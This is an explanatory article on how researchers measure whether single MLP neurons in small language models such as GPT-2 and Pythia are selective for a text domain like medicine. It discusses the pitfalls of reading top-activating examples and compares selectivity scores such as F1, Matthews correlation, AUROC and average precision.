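# Measuring the domain selectivity of single MLP neurons in small language models

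## Neurons, domains and what it means to be selective

A language model such as GPT-2 contains tens of thousands of neurons, small computing units that each produce one number for every piece of text the model processes. Some seem to specialise in one kind of text, such as French, patents or medical abstracts, and produce high values on it. Domain selectivity is the extent to which a neuron is active on one kind of text and inactive on the rest. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal computations, and a reliable label on a neuron helps them learn part of what the model has extracted from its input. A wrong label can mislead them about text on which nobody has checked the neuron.

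### From text to a neuron's value

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of at least several hundred numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. It then uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

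The residual stream is the running vector at a token's position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector for "culture" can contain information from the preceding word "bacterial". MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers process the vector at each position separately. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer. Because attention has already mixed in earlier text, the same neuron can take a high value on "culture" in a laboratory report and a low value on "culture" in a travel guide.

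In Pythia, one of the model families researchers use most for this work, the attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives nothing from attention and its neurons depend only on the current token. A neuron in that layer can therefore respond to medical vocabulary but not to medical context.

For neuron $j$, the calculation as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it is

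$$a_j = \mathrm{GeLU}(\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{in}}^{j} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\mathrm{in}}^{j})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one token after a normalisation step. The pre-activation is the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with the neuron's input weights $\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{in}}^{j}$, plus the bias $b_{\mathrm{in}}^{j}$. Applying GeLU to it gives the activation $a_j$, a single number for this neuron on this token. The activation scales the neuron's output weights, and the layer adds the result, $a_j \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{out}}^{j}$, to the residual stream along with the contributions of its other neurons. The input weights and bias determine which text activates the neuron, while the output weights determine how its activation affects later layers and the prediction. Selectivity concerns only which text activates the neuron, so a perfectly selective neuron could still have little effect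 on what the model predicts.

Single neurons are worth studying only because the MLP layer is nonlinear. In a purely linear layer, one could multiply the hidden units by any invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the weights that follow, and get a model with identical outputs and completely different neurons. GeLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each hidden unit separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) calls the result a privileged basis, which encourages training to align meaningful properties of the text with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. The residual stream has no such basis, and its individual entries are not neurons in this sense.

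There is some evidence that the incentive affects real models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that single neurons detected compound words such as "social security" better than single directions from a randomly mixed version of the same layer.

### When does a neuron fire?

The older ReLU function outputs zero for every negative input, which gives a neuron a clean "off" state. GeLU does not. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as

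$$\mathrm{GeLU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below $x$. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, and very negative ones come out close to zero. In between, the output dips below zero, to about −0.17 at an input near −0.75, and then climbs back. An activation of −0.01 may therefore come from a pre-activation of −0.02 or from one of about −2.7.

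Saying that a neuron "fires" is meaningful only relative to a stated threshold. Zero is a natural choice, and Gurnee and colleagues (2024) use it to report how often neurons are active. Since $\Phi(x)$ is always positive, an activation exceeds zero exactly when the pre-activation does, so the choice of which one to record matters only at other thresholds. The choice also affects how plots look. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) often draw histograms of pre-activations, because GeLU maps all strongly negative values close to zero, which produces a huge spike there.

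### The models and the text

Most published work on domain neurons uses two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, both small by current standards. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for this kind of research. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens of public data in the same order.

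| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | MLP neurons per layer | MLP neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

Neuron counts are a more reliable measure of model size here than parameter counts, which differ between papers. Biderman and colleagues give the smallest GPT-2 124 million parameters, while the 2024 paper by Gurnee and colleagues lists 160 million for the same architecture. The larger figure probably counts the token embedding twice, since GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output.

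Looking up a particular neuron also requires knowing which copy of the model a paper used. The 2023 experiments used an early version of Pythia that EleutherAI has since replaced, so a neuron's number in that paper may not refer to the same neuron in the current release. The GPT-2 models in the 2024 paper are five small and five medium replications, each trained from a different random initialization.

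Measuring selectivity requires labeled text, which usually comes from the Pile, the corpus on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources and recorded each document's source, which can serve as a domain label without further annotation. PubMed Central, a collection of full biomedical articles, makes up 14.40% of the corpus by bytes, and PubMed Abstracts another 3.07%. GitHub code accounts for 7.59% and the background sections of US patents for 3.65%. A held-out test portion, 0.1% of the whole, contains more than 1 GiB of text.

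These convenient labels record a document's source rather than its subject. PubMed covers biomedical research in general, including much that isn't medicine. Medical writing also appears under other labels, in web pages, Wikipedia and patents on drugs and devices. A GitHub file may begin with licence text before any code, so the 2023 paper skips the first fifty tokens of code files. Every token also inherits its document's label, so the word "the" in a PubMed abstract counts as medical text.

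That last convention is deliberate in studies of context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text, whatever the individual token. A neuron that fires only on drug names may be just as specific to medicine, but the convention penalizes it because it is inactive on nearly every token in a medical abstract.

The GPT-2 replications have a further mismatch, because they were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, rather than on the Pile. Researchers who test them on PubMed abstracts are measuring the neurons on text quite unlike their training data.

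### One feature or several

The 2023 paper's working definition of a feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise. A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons remain a standard difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and adds that this is not necessarily a failure of training.

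The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because activity in one direction looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference stays low. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks.

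If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because features may not align with individual neurons even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues expected at least some domains to get a neuron to themselves. Knowing that a text is French or Python helps predict nearly every token in it, which makes the feature valuable enough to justify a dedicated neuron. The model also has to infer the feature from many small clues, which blurs the line between present and absent and makes interference from other features more damaging.

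Their own appendix contains a consideration on the other side. Python code and romance novels practically never occur in the same passage, so a neuron could serve both, and later layers could work out from the rest of the residual stream which of the two was present. The same would hold for medicine and Go code. This seems to me​—

and this is a judgement, not a finding—the more serious worry for a domain label, because nobody looks for Go code when checking a medicine neuron. The 2023 paper itself calls monosemanticity extremely difficult to prove, since a neuron may also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample.

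Few neurons have neat labels. In a 2023 experiment described in Keller and Eisenmann's 2026 review of the field, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of a GPT-2 model. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority.

Deciding what counts as one feature is also partly a matter of taste. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is a cutlery neuron, because its several facets share a meaning. By the same reasoning, a neuron that fires on cardiology, pharmacology and veterinary science might be a medicine neuron or a biology neuron, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them.

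### Precision and recall

Calling a neuron a "medicine neuron" could mean that the text is usually medical when the neuron fires, or that the neuron usually fires when the text is medical. One can be true while the other is false. Given an activation threshold and a domain label for every token, each token falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the neuron fires and whether the text is medical. The counts below are invented for illustration. They describe a sample of one million tokens, of which 30,000 come from PubMed abstracts, roughly their share of the Pile.

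| | Text is medical | Text is not medical |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 24,000 (true positives) | 16,000 (false positives) |
| Neuron does not fire | 6,000 (false negatives) | 954,000 (true negatives) |

Precision answers the question about the text. It is the share of the neuron's firings that fall in the domain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{24{,}000}{40{,}000} = 60\%$$

Recall answers the question about the neuron. It is the share of the domain's tokens on which the neuron fires:

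$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{24{,}000}{30{,}000} = 80\%$$

This neuron fires on fewer than 2% of non-medical tokens, yet those tokens account for two in five of its firings. This happens because the base rate, the domain's share of the text used to measure the neuron, is low. Only 3% of the text is medical, so even a small error rate on the other 97% produces many false firings.

Gurnee and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that high recall with low precision suggests either a polysemantic neuron or a feature broader than the label, such as scientific prose in general. High precision with low recall suggests a feature narrower than the label, perhaps dosages or the names of diseases.

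Precision and recall also depend on the threshold. At a much higher threshold, the invented neuron might fire on only 3,000 tokens, 2,940 of them medical. Its precision would then be 98% and its recall just under 10%, although the neuron itself would be the same. Raising the threshold often increases precision, but not always, and it can never increase recall.

The opening figure of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) shows a candidate for a domain-selective neuron, one that "activates in medical contexts (e.g. pubmed abstracts) but not in non-medical distributions". The first half of that caption is a claim about recall and the second half a claim about precision, but neither comes with a threshold or a number. On a strict reading, the neuron would have to fire even on ordinary words such as "were" and "the" inside an abstract, and stay below the threshold on all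 text from outside PubMed, which makes up more than 80% of the Pile.

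## What a neuron's strongest examples show and what they hide

Researchers usually begin labelling a neuron by reading its top-activating examples, the texts on which it reached its highest values. They look for something the texts share and name the neuron after it, for example "medical". This requires no labelled text or prior guess about what the neuron responds to, so it is a natural first step for a model with tens of thousands of unexplained neurons.

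### From a corpus to a label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over a large corpus, cut into excerpts, and compute every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, keep the 20 or so excerpts that contain its highest values and discard the rest.
3. Read those excerpts, with the activations marked on the tokens, and look for a common pattern.
4. Write the pattern down as a short label.

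The method needs little storage because it discards nearly all activations. Pythia-70M has 12,288 MLP neurons, so a run over 300 million tokens produces about 3.7 trillion activations, while keeping 20 excerpts per neuron leaves fewer than 250,000 excerpts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 sparse-probing paper, built Neuroscope, a website that shows the strongest examples for each neuron in a range of models, with 20 excerpts of 1,024 tokens per neuron.

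*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) describes an earlier study of feed-forward layers that treated each hidden unit as a pattern detector. The researchers retrieved the texts on which a unit's activation was highest and asked people to identify patterns in them.

The ranking normally depends only on the token in each excerpt where the neuron is most active. That suits a neuron that responds to particular words. For a context neuron, the peak matters less than the hundreds of tokens around it, so the reader also has to check whether the neuron is active on those.

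### What twenty tokens can establish

Reading a neuron's twenty strongest tokens out of 300 million amounts to measuring precision at a threshold so high that only those twenty pass. If all of them are medical, precision at that threshold is 100%, but recall is practically zero. If 3% of the corpus is medical, it contains nine million medical tokens, and the twenty make up about 0.0002% of them.

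The list shows very little about how selective a neuron is at lower thresholds. The invented neuron from earlier fires on 4% of all tokens with a precision of 60%, so over 300 million tokens it fires 12 million times, including 4.8 million times outside medicine. Its top 20 examples could still all be medical, because only the 20 highest of those 12 million values need to fall on medical text. A neuron with a precision of 99% could produce the same list.

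The way the procedure selects examples is a bigger problem than how few it selects. If a researcher drew 20 of the invented neuron's firings at random, about eight would be non-medical, and the chance of drawing only medical ones would be $0.6^{20}$, or roughly 1 in 27,000. If all 20 random firings from a neuron were medical, that would be fairly good evidence for a precision above 86%, since a neuron with 86% precision would produce such a sample only 5% of the time. Twenty top examples don't support that inference, because a neuron's weaker activations may come from quite different text.

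### One BERT neuron, three patterns

A list of top examples also depends on which corpus the researcher happened to run. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how much. BERT is an older language model from Google that researchers often use to turn sentences into vectors. The experiment used the base version without any further training and 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

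- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 passages from a random subset of English Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

BERT places a special marker token at the start of each input, and the final-layer vector at that position serves as a summary of the sentence. The vector has 768 entries, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus by the neuron's value and read the ten sentences with the highest values.

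Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each of three corpora. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. A researcher with only one of these corpora could easily have labeled the neuron by the pattern found there, and would have had no reason to doubt the label.

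To find out how common this was, the team built an annotation tool that showed ten sentences at a time. These were either the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or a random sample from the corpus. Two people judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

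| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random draws, so they were not simply inventing them. But a pattern found in one corpus rarely appeared in another. After the team merged patterns with the same meaning, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

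The sample is small. The paper reports 25 neurons, but that is the sum of its counts for the separate corpora, so each case is probably one neuron in one corpus, and there are probably fewer than 25 different neurons.

### Why the patterns appeared

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three sources for the illusion. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. In a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors, the four corpora formed separate clusters, and a linear classifier could distinguish them with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any given direction therefore come from a different region of the space in each corpus.

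That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The second proposed source is that BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences in a corpus that lie farthest along a direction will tend to resemble one another, even if the direction itself has no meaning.

The team tested this by measuring how similar a neuron's top sentences were to each other and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. They scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. Sets in which annotators had seen a pattern averaged 0.026, compared with 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). The paper concludes that the patterns arise mainly from this local similarity. The difference supports local similarity as a cause, but "mainly" seems too strong when the scores are so close to zero. In two of the four corpora taken separately, the difference was not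 significant at the 5% level.

The third source is annotator error. Some annotators reported about one pattern for every two sets they read, while another reported more than three for every two.

Odd sentences were overrepresented in the lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions took up 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the team removed the most unusual 1% and then the most unusual 10%, so these sentences alone do not explain it.

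Some neurons did track something stable across the four corpora, though their top ten sentences did not reveal it. The team took 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's activations to the highest. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs in any single corpus, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs.

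These results apply only loosely to MLP neurons. The experiment studied entries of BERT's final vector, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer, and it used whole sentences rather than tokens. No nonlinearity sets those entries apart from other directions, which may be why random directions looked just as meaningful. An MLP neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own, so the illusion could be weaker there.

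### A Pythia neuron and the German "Schönhe"

The same mistake is possible with MLP neurons in Pythia. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to compound words, such as "prime factors", but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that separated the compound from its parts almost perfectly. But when they tested a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

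Gurnee and colleagues' main example is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in the second MLP layer of Pythia-70M (layers are numbered from zero). On 300 million tokens from the Pile's test set, it fired on "prime factors", on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and on many other sequences with no common theme. They say that their plot of these triggers shows only a small part of what activates the neuron.

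Then they ran the neuron on 10 billion tokens of the Pile's training portion. In 16 of the top 20 examples, it peaked on the token "he" inside German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone reading that list would have labelled it a neuron for a fragment of German, which is accurate for its very highest values but not for most of what it does.

Adding more text did not help here. When the corpus grows from 300 million to 10 billion tokens but the list stays at 20, the list goes from covering one token in 15 million to one in 500 million. A larger corpus also contains more rare strings, and if one of them matches the neuron's input weights unusually well, it can fill the list. The larger run therefore showed the neuron's maximum more accurately but its ordinary behaviour less accurately.

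N111 is in an early layer, where Gurnee and colleagues expect heavy superposition. They found much cleaner behaviour in some context neurons, mostly in middle layers, so N111 is a poor guide to how often a domain label fails. It does show that a thoroughly polysemantic neuron can have a consistent set of 20 strongest examples.

### Labels written by GPT-4

No team can read 20 excerpts for each of several hundred thousand neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the task to GPT-4. For each neuron, they recorded activations on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts and gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest values, along with the activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short label. In a separate step, it received only the label and some text, and predicted the neuron's activations. The label's score is the correlation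 between the predicted and actual activations.

The team labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Only about 1,000 neurons got good labels. OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, counts a label as good if it scored at least 0.8. The company adds that a high-scoring label could still do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

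Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these labels. They counted about 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%, and drew 300 at random. For each label they ran two checks:

- To see whether the neuron fires when the label applies, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put each into a sentence, and recorded whether the neuron's activation was above zero.
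- To see whether the label applies when the neuron fires, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the label.

Manual checks found more than 95% of the test sentences valid, and the team removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its label (its recall), and only 50% of the strings it fired on fitted the label (its precision). The paper swaps these two names because it treats the label as a prediction about the neuron. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons.

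The errors often show what a better label would have been. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to fire on days of the week without "on" before them. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" was about as active on words for large changes, such as "drastic" and "major". In a manual review of 100 labels that omitted some of a neuron's triggers, at least six omitted the opposite of the labelled concept. More often, the neuron also fired on a coherent group of words unrelated to the label.

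Such labels could score at least 0.8 because, according to Huang and colleagues, each score rests on only ten excerpts, five of which are top examples. Within the 300 labels, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that leaves little room for a correlation.

The test was strict in treating any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response counted the same as a strong one, and a label that described the strong responses well would still fail. The 50% precision also depends on the mix of test sentences, half of which the team constructed to fit the label, and precision on ordinary text could well be lower. Still, the labels came from top examples and the test covered activations of every size, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.56 is a reasonable measure of what top examples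 leave out.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's output. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of some neurons with their values from the same prompt about the year 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. The swap worked far better when they chose neurons that were measurably active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others. Replacing the activation of a single neuron did not change the answer in any of their tasks.

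### The case for top examples

Top examples are still useful. They are easy to collect for every neuron, and they can suggest hypotheses that no researcher would have thought to test. Huang and colleagues themselves accept GPT-4's labels as a way to explore hypotheses. Top examples also help researchers decide which neurons to measure first. A suspected medicine neuron is a good candidate if its top 20 excerpts all come from PubMed, and a lower priority if they have nothing in common.

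A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is also proportional to its activation, so an activation of 6 adds six times as much as an activation of 1. The top examples are therefore the texts where the neuron changes the model's internal state most on a single token. Over a whole corpus, though, millions of weak activations may add up to far more than the few strongest ones.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, offer a more specific defence. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights promote one particular next word, such as "go". For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly out of 10,000 from the Pile. They argue that such neurons are likely to behave consistently whatever the context, and that the Pile is varied enough to expose a pattern that holds in only one kind of text. Every set of top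 prompts they examined came from at least two of the Pile's sources, and most from four or more. They acknowledge that they looked only at the top of each neuron's range.

This defence does not extend to domain neurons. Varied sources are reassuring when the label is a word that could occur anywhere. But a true medicine neuron should have top examples from very few sources, and so would a polysemantic neuron whose strongest feature happened to be medical. Neo and colleagues say the illusion could still occur in this case.

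### Reading more than the top

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure on several corpora. This is easy with the Pile, because researchers can use its source labels to make a separate top-20 list for each source. If the lists for web pages, Wikipedia and patents also consist of medical passages, the neuron's medical label becomes more credible, since medical writing occurs in all three sources.

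Another remedy is to sample at every activation level. The researcher divides the neuron's positive range into bands, draws excerpts at random from each and counts how many are medical. To estimate overall precision, the result for each band needs a weight equal to that band's share of all firings:

$$\text{precision} = \sum_b (\text{share of firings in band } b) \times (\text{share of band } b \text{ that is medical})$$

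Suppose the top band holds 1% of the firings and is entirely medical, the middle band holds 19% and is 90% medical, and the bottom band holds 80% and is 52% medical. The weighted precision is about 60%. A plain average of the three bands would give 81%, because it counts the top band as heavily as the bottom one. In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues make the related criticism that studies asking crowdworkers to judge labels give unreliable results because they typically show only the highest-activating inputs.

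A quicker check is to average the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport. Most of these neurons responded to words about the sport in general, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

The most demanding check is to look for strong activations in text where the domain should be absent. A random sample of non-medical text is a weak test because it will contain few examples of any rare trigger. Similarly, EleutherAI found that randomly chosen counterexamples give little information about the precision of automatic labels for features from sparse autoencoders, a newer method that extracts features spread over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest reading a neuron's strongest examples from text that should not activate it. Their French neuron,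 for instance, also fires on French names in other languages, which fits its label, while an unrelated trigger would count against it.

For a medicine neuron, the search could cover Go code, court opinions and fiction separately. Each excerpt needs to be listed with its activation, because every corpus has a top 20, even one on which the neuron never fires. If the highest value in Go code is below zero, the top Go excerpts need no explanation. If the highest value is close to those in PubMed abstracts, the neuron responds to something besides medicine, even if its overall top 20 looks entirely medical.

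## Scores for selectivity and how far they can be trusted

Measuring a neuron at every activation level produces a long table of activations and domain labels. Researchers usually condense this table into one score so that they can compare thousands of neurons. The common scores measure different things, so the same neuron can look almost perfectly selective for medicine on one score and mediocre on another.

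### One neuron, counted by activation level

This table describes an invented neuron, different from the one in the earlier example. The sample contains 10 million tokens, of which 500,000 (5%) are medical.

| Activation | Medical tokens | Other tokens | Share medical | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 2,000 | 40 | 98% | 5 |
| 2 to 4 | 38,000 | 9,960 | 79% | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 110,000 | 140,000 | 44% | 1.5 |
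| 0 to 1 | 150,000 | 1,350,000 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Zero | 200,000 | 8,000,000 | 2% | 0 |

A real GeLU neuron would have small negative values in the bottom row. Setting them to zero keeps the arithmetic simple.

Almost all of this neuron's top examples would be medical, but over the whole sample its activation is above zero on 300,000 medical tokens and 1.5 million non-medical tokens.

### Scores that need a threshold

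Precision among the top $k$ is the number behind every list of top examples:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{\text{medical tokens among the } k \text{ highest activations}}{k}$$

For the invented neuron, the figure is 98% at $k$ = 2,040, 80% at $k$ = 50,000 and 17% at $k$ = 1.8 million, so it is hard to interpret without knowing $k$.

F1 combines precision with recall by taking their harmonic mean:

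$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two, so a neuron with 98% precision and 0.4% recall has an $F_1$ of only about 0.8%. Some papers instead use intersection over union (IoU), $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$. Since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, both scores always rank neurons in the same order.

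F1 ignores true negatives, which makes its values hard to read on their own. A neuron that fires at random on half of all tokens gets an F1 of 0.09 in this sample, but it would get 0.5 in a sample that was half medical. The Matthews correlation avoids this by using all four cells:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case whether the neuron fires and whether the token is medical. It runs from −1 to 1, and a neuron that fires at random scores about zero on any sample.

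Informedness compares how often the neuron fires inside and outside the domain:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} - \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Specificity is the share of non-medical tokens on which the neuron does not fire. A neuron that fires on 60% of medical tokens and 16% of the rest has an informedness of 0.44.

| Neuron fires if activation is | Precision | Recall | F1 | Matthews correlation | Informedness |
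|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 4 | 98% | 0.4% | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| above 2 | 80% | 8% | 0.145 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| above 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.375 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| above 0 | 17% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

F1 and the Matthews correlation are highest at a threshold of 1, while informedness is highest at zero, where five of every six firings are non-medical. The 1.5 million false positives hardly reduce informedness, because they make up only 16% of the 9.5 million non-medical tokens. Informedness is a reasonable measure of how differently the neuron responds to medical and non-medical text, but it is misleading as a guide to whether the text is medical when the neuron fires.

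### Scores that use every activation

The remaining scores need no threshold. The simplest is the class-mean index, which compares the neuron's average activation inside and outside the domain:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\text{med}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\text{med}} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

The invented neuron averages 0.728 on medical tokens and 0.096 on others, so its index is about 0.77. However, 72% of its total activation falls on non-medical text, because the sample contains 19 times as much non-medical text as medical text. An index of 0.9 means that the medical average is 19 times the non-medical one, so half of such a neuron's total activation in this sample would still fall outside medicine.

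*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses an index that ranges from 0 to 1. It takes a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, then divides their difference by their sum. The paper applied the index to image classifiers, and the range holds only if activations are never negative. GeLU activations can be negative, and averages of 0.10 and −0.05 give an index of 3. Anyone using the index on GPT-2 or Pythia needs to set negative activations to zero first.

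AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the activations. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random medical token has a higher activation than a random non-medical one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(a_{\text{med}} > a_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(a_{\text{med}} = a_{\text{other}})$$

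A neuron unrelated to medicine has an AUROC of 0.5. The invented neuron has an AUROC of about 0.74 if all tokens within a band count as tied. In a third of the pairs in that calculation, the neuron is at zero on both tokens. A real GeLU neuron would have slightly different negative values on those tokens, so part of its AUROC would depend on how it ranks text on which it does not fire.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or average precision, replaces the false-positive rate with precision. Going down through the thresholds, it weights the precision at each one by the recall gained there:

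$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

With the five bands as thresholds, the invented neuron scores about 0.24. An unrelated neuron would score 0.05, the base rate, so 0.24 is nearly five times chance. The neuron looks much worse here than on AUROC because precision measures false positives as a share of the neuron's firings rather than as a share of the much larger amount of non-medical text.

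Pearson correlation between the activation and a label of 1 for medical and 0 for other text can be written as

$$r = \frac{(\mu_{\text{med}} - \mu_{\text{other}})\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

where $p$ is the base rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activation over all tokens. For the invented neuron $r$ is about 0.39, and its square, 0.15, is the share of the activation's variance that the label explains. Large activations have a strong influence on $r$. The 0.5% of tokens above 2 supply about a third of the sum of squared activations.

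### Average precision across GPT-2

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) introduced average precision as a score for single language-model neurons in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. They collected 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained the concept and 100 to 1,000 that did not. For each concept, they took every unit's highest value in each sentence and used average precision to measure how well those values separated the two sets. They counted a unit as an expert on the concept if its average precision was high enough.

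Most of the concepts (1,344) were word senses, such as "chair" meaning a seat. Their negative sentences did not contain the word, so a unit that merely detected the word could get a perfect score. The other 297 were homographs, for which the positive and negative sentences contained the same word with different meanings, so a unit could distinguish the two sets only by using the context.

| Model | Units examined | Word senses with an expert | Homographs with an expert |
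|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 82,944 | 24 of 1,344 | 4 of 297 |
| GPT-2 medium | 221,184 | 49 of 1,344 | 9 of 297 |
| GPT-2 large | 414,720 | 202 of 1,344 | 10 of 297 |

The threshold was very high, at an average precision of 0.997 for word senses and 0.985 for homographs. Suau and colleagues chose these values to make the number of experts track the models' benchmark results as closely as possible, not because of any property of the units. At a threshold of 0.95, far more concepts had an expert. Larger models also have more units to choose from, which may account for part of the increase.

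The homograph results are closer to the problem of a medicine neuron, since both depend on context, and they are much weaker. The units examined also included the outputs of attention layers and of the layers that write back to the residual stream, as well as MLP neurons. In GPT-2 large, the expanding MLP layers had only a third more units than the expanding attention layers but had experts on about 3.5 times as many concepts.

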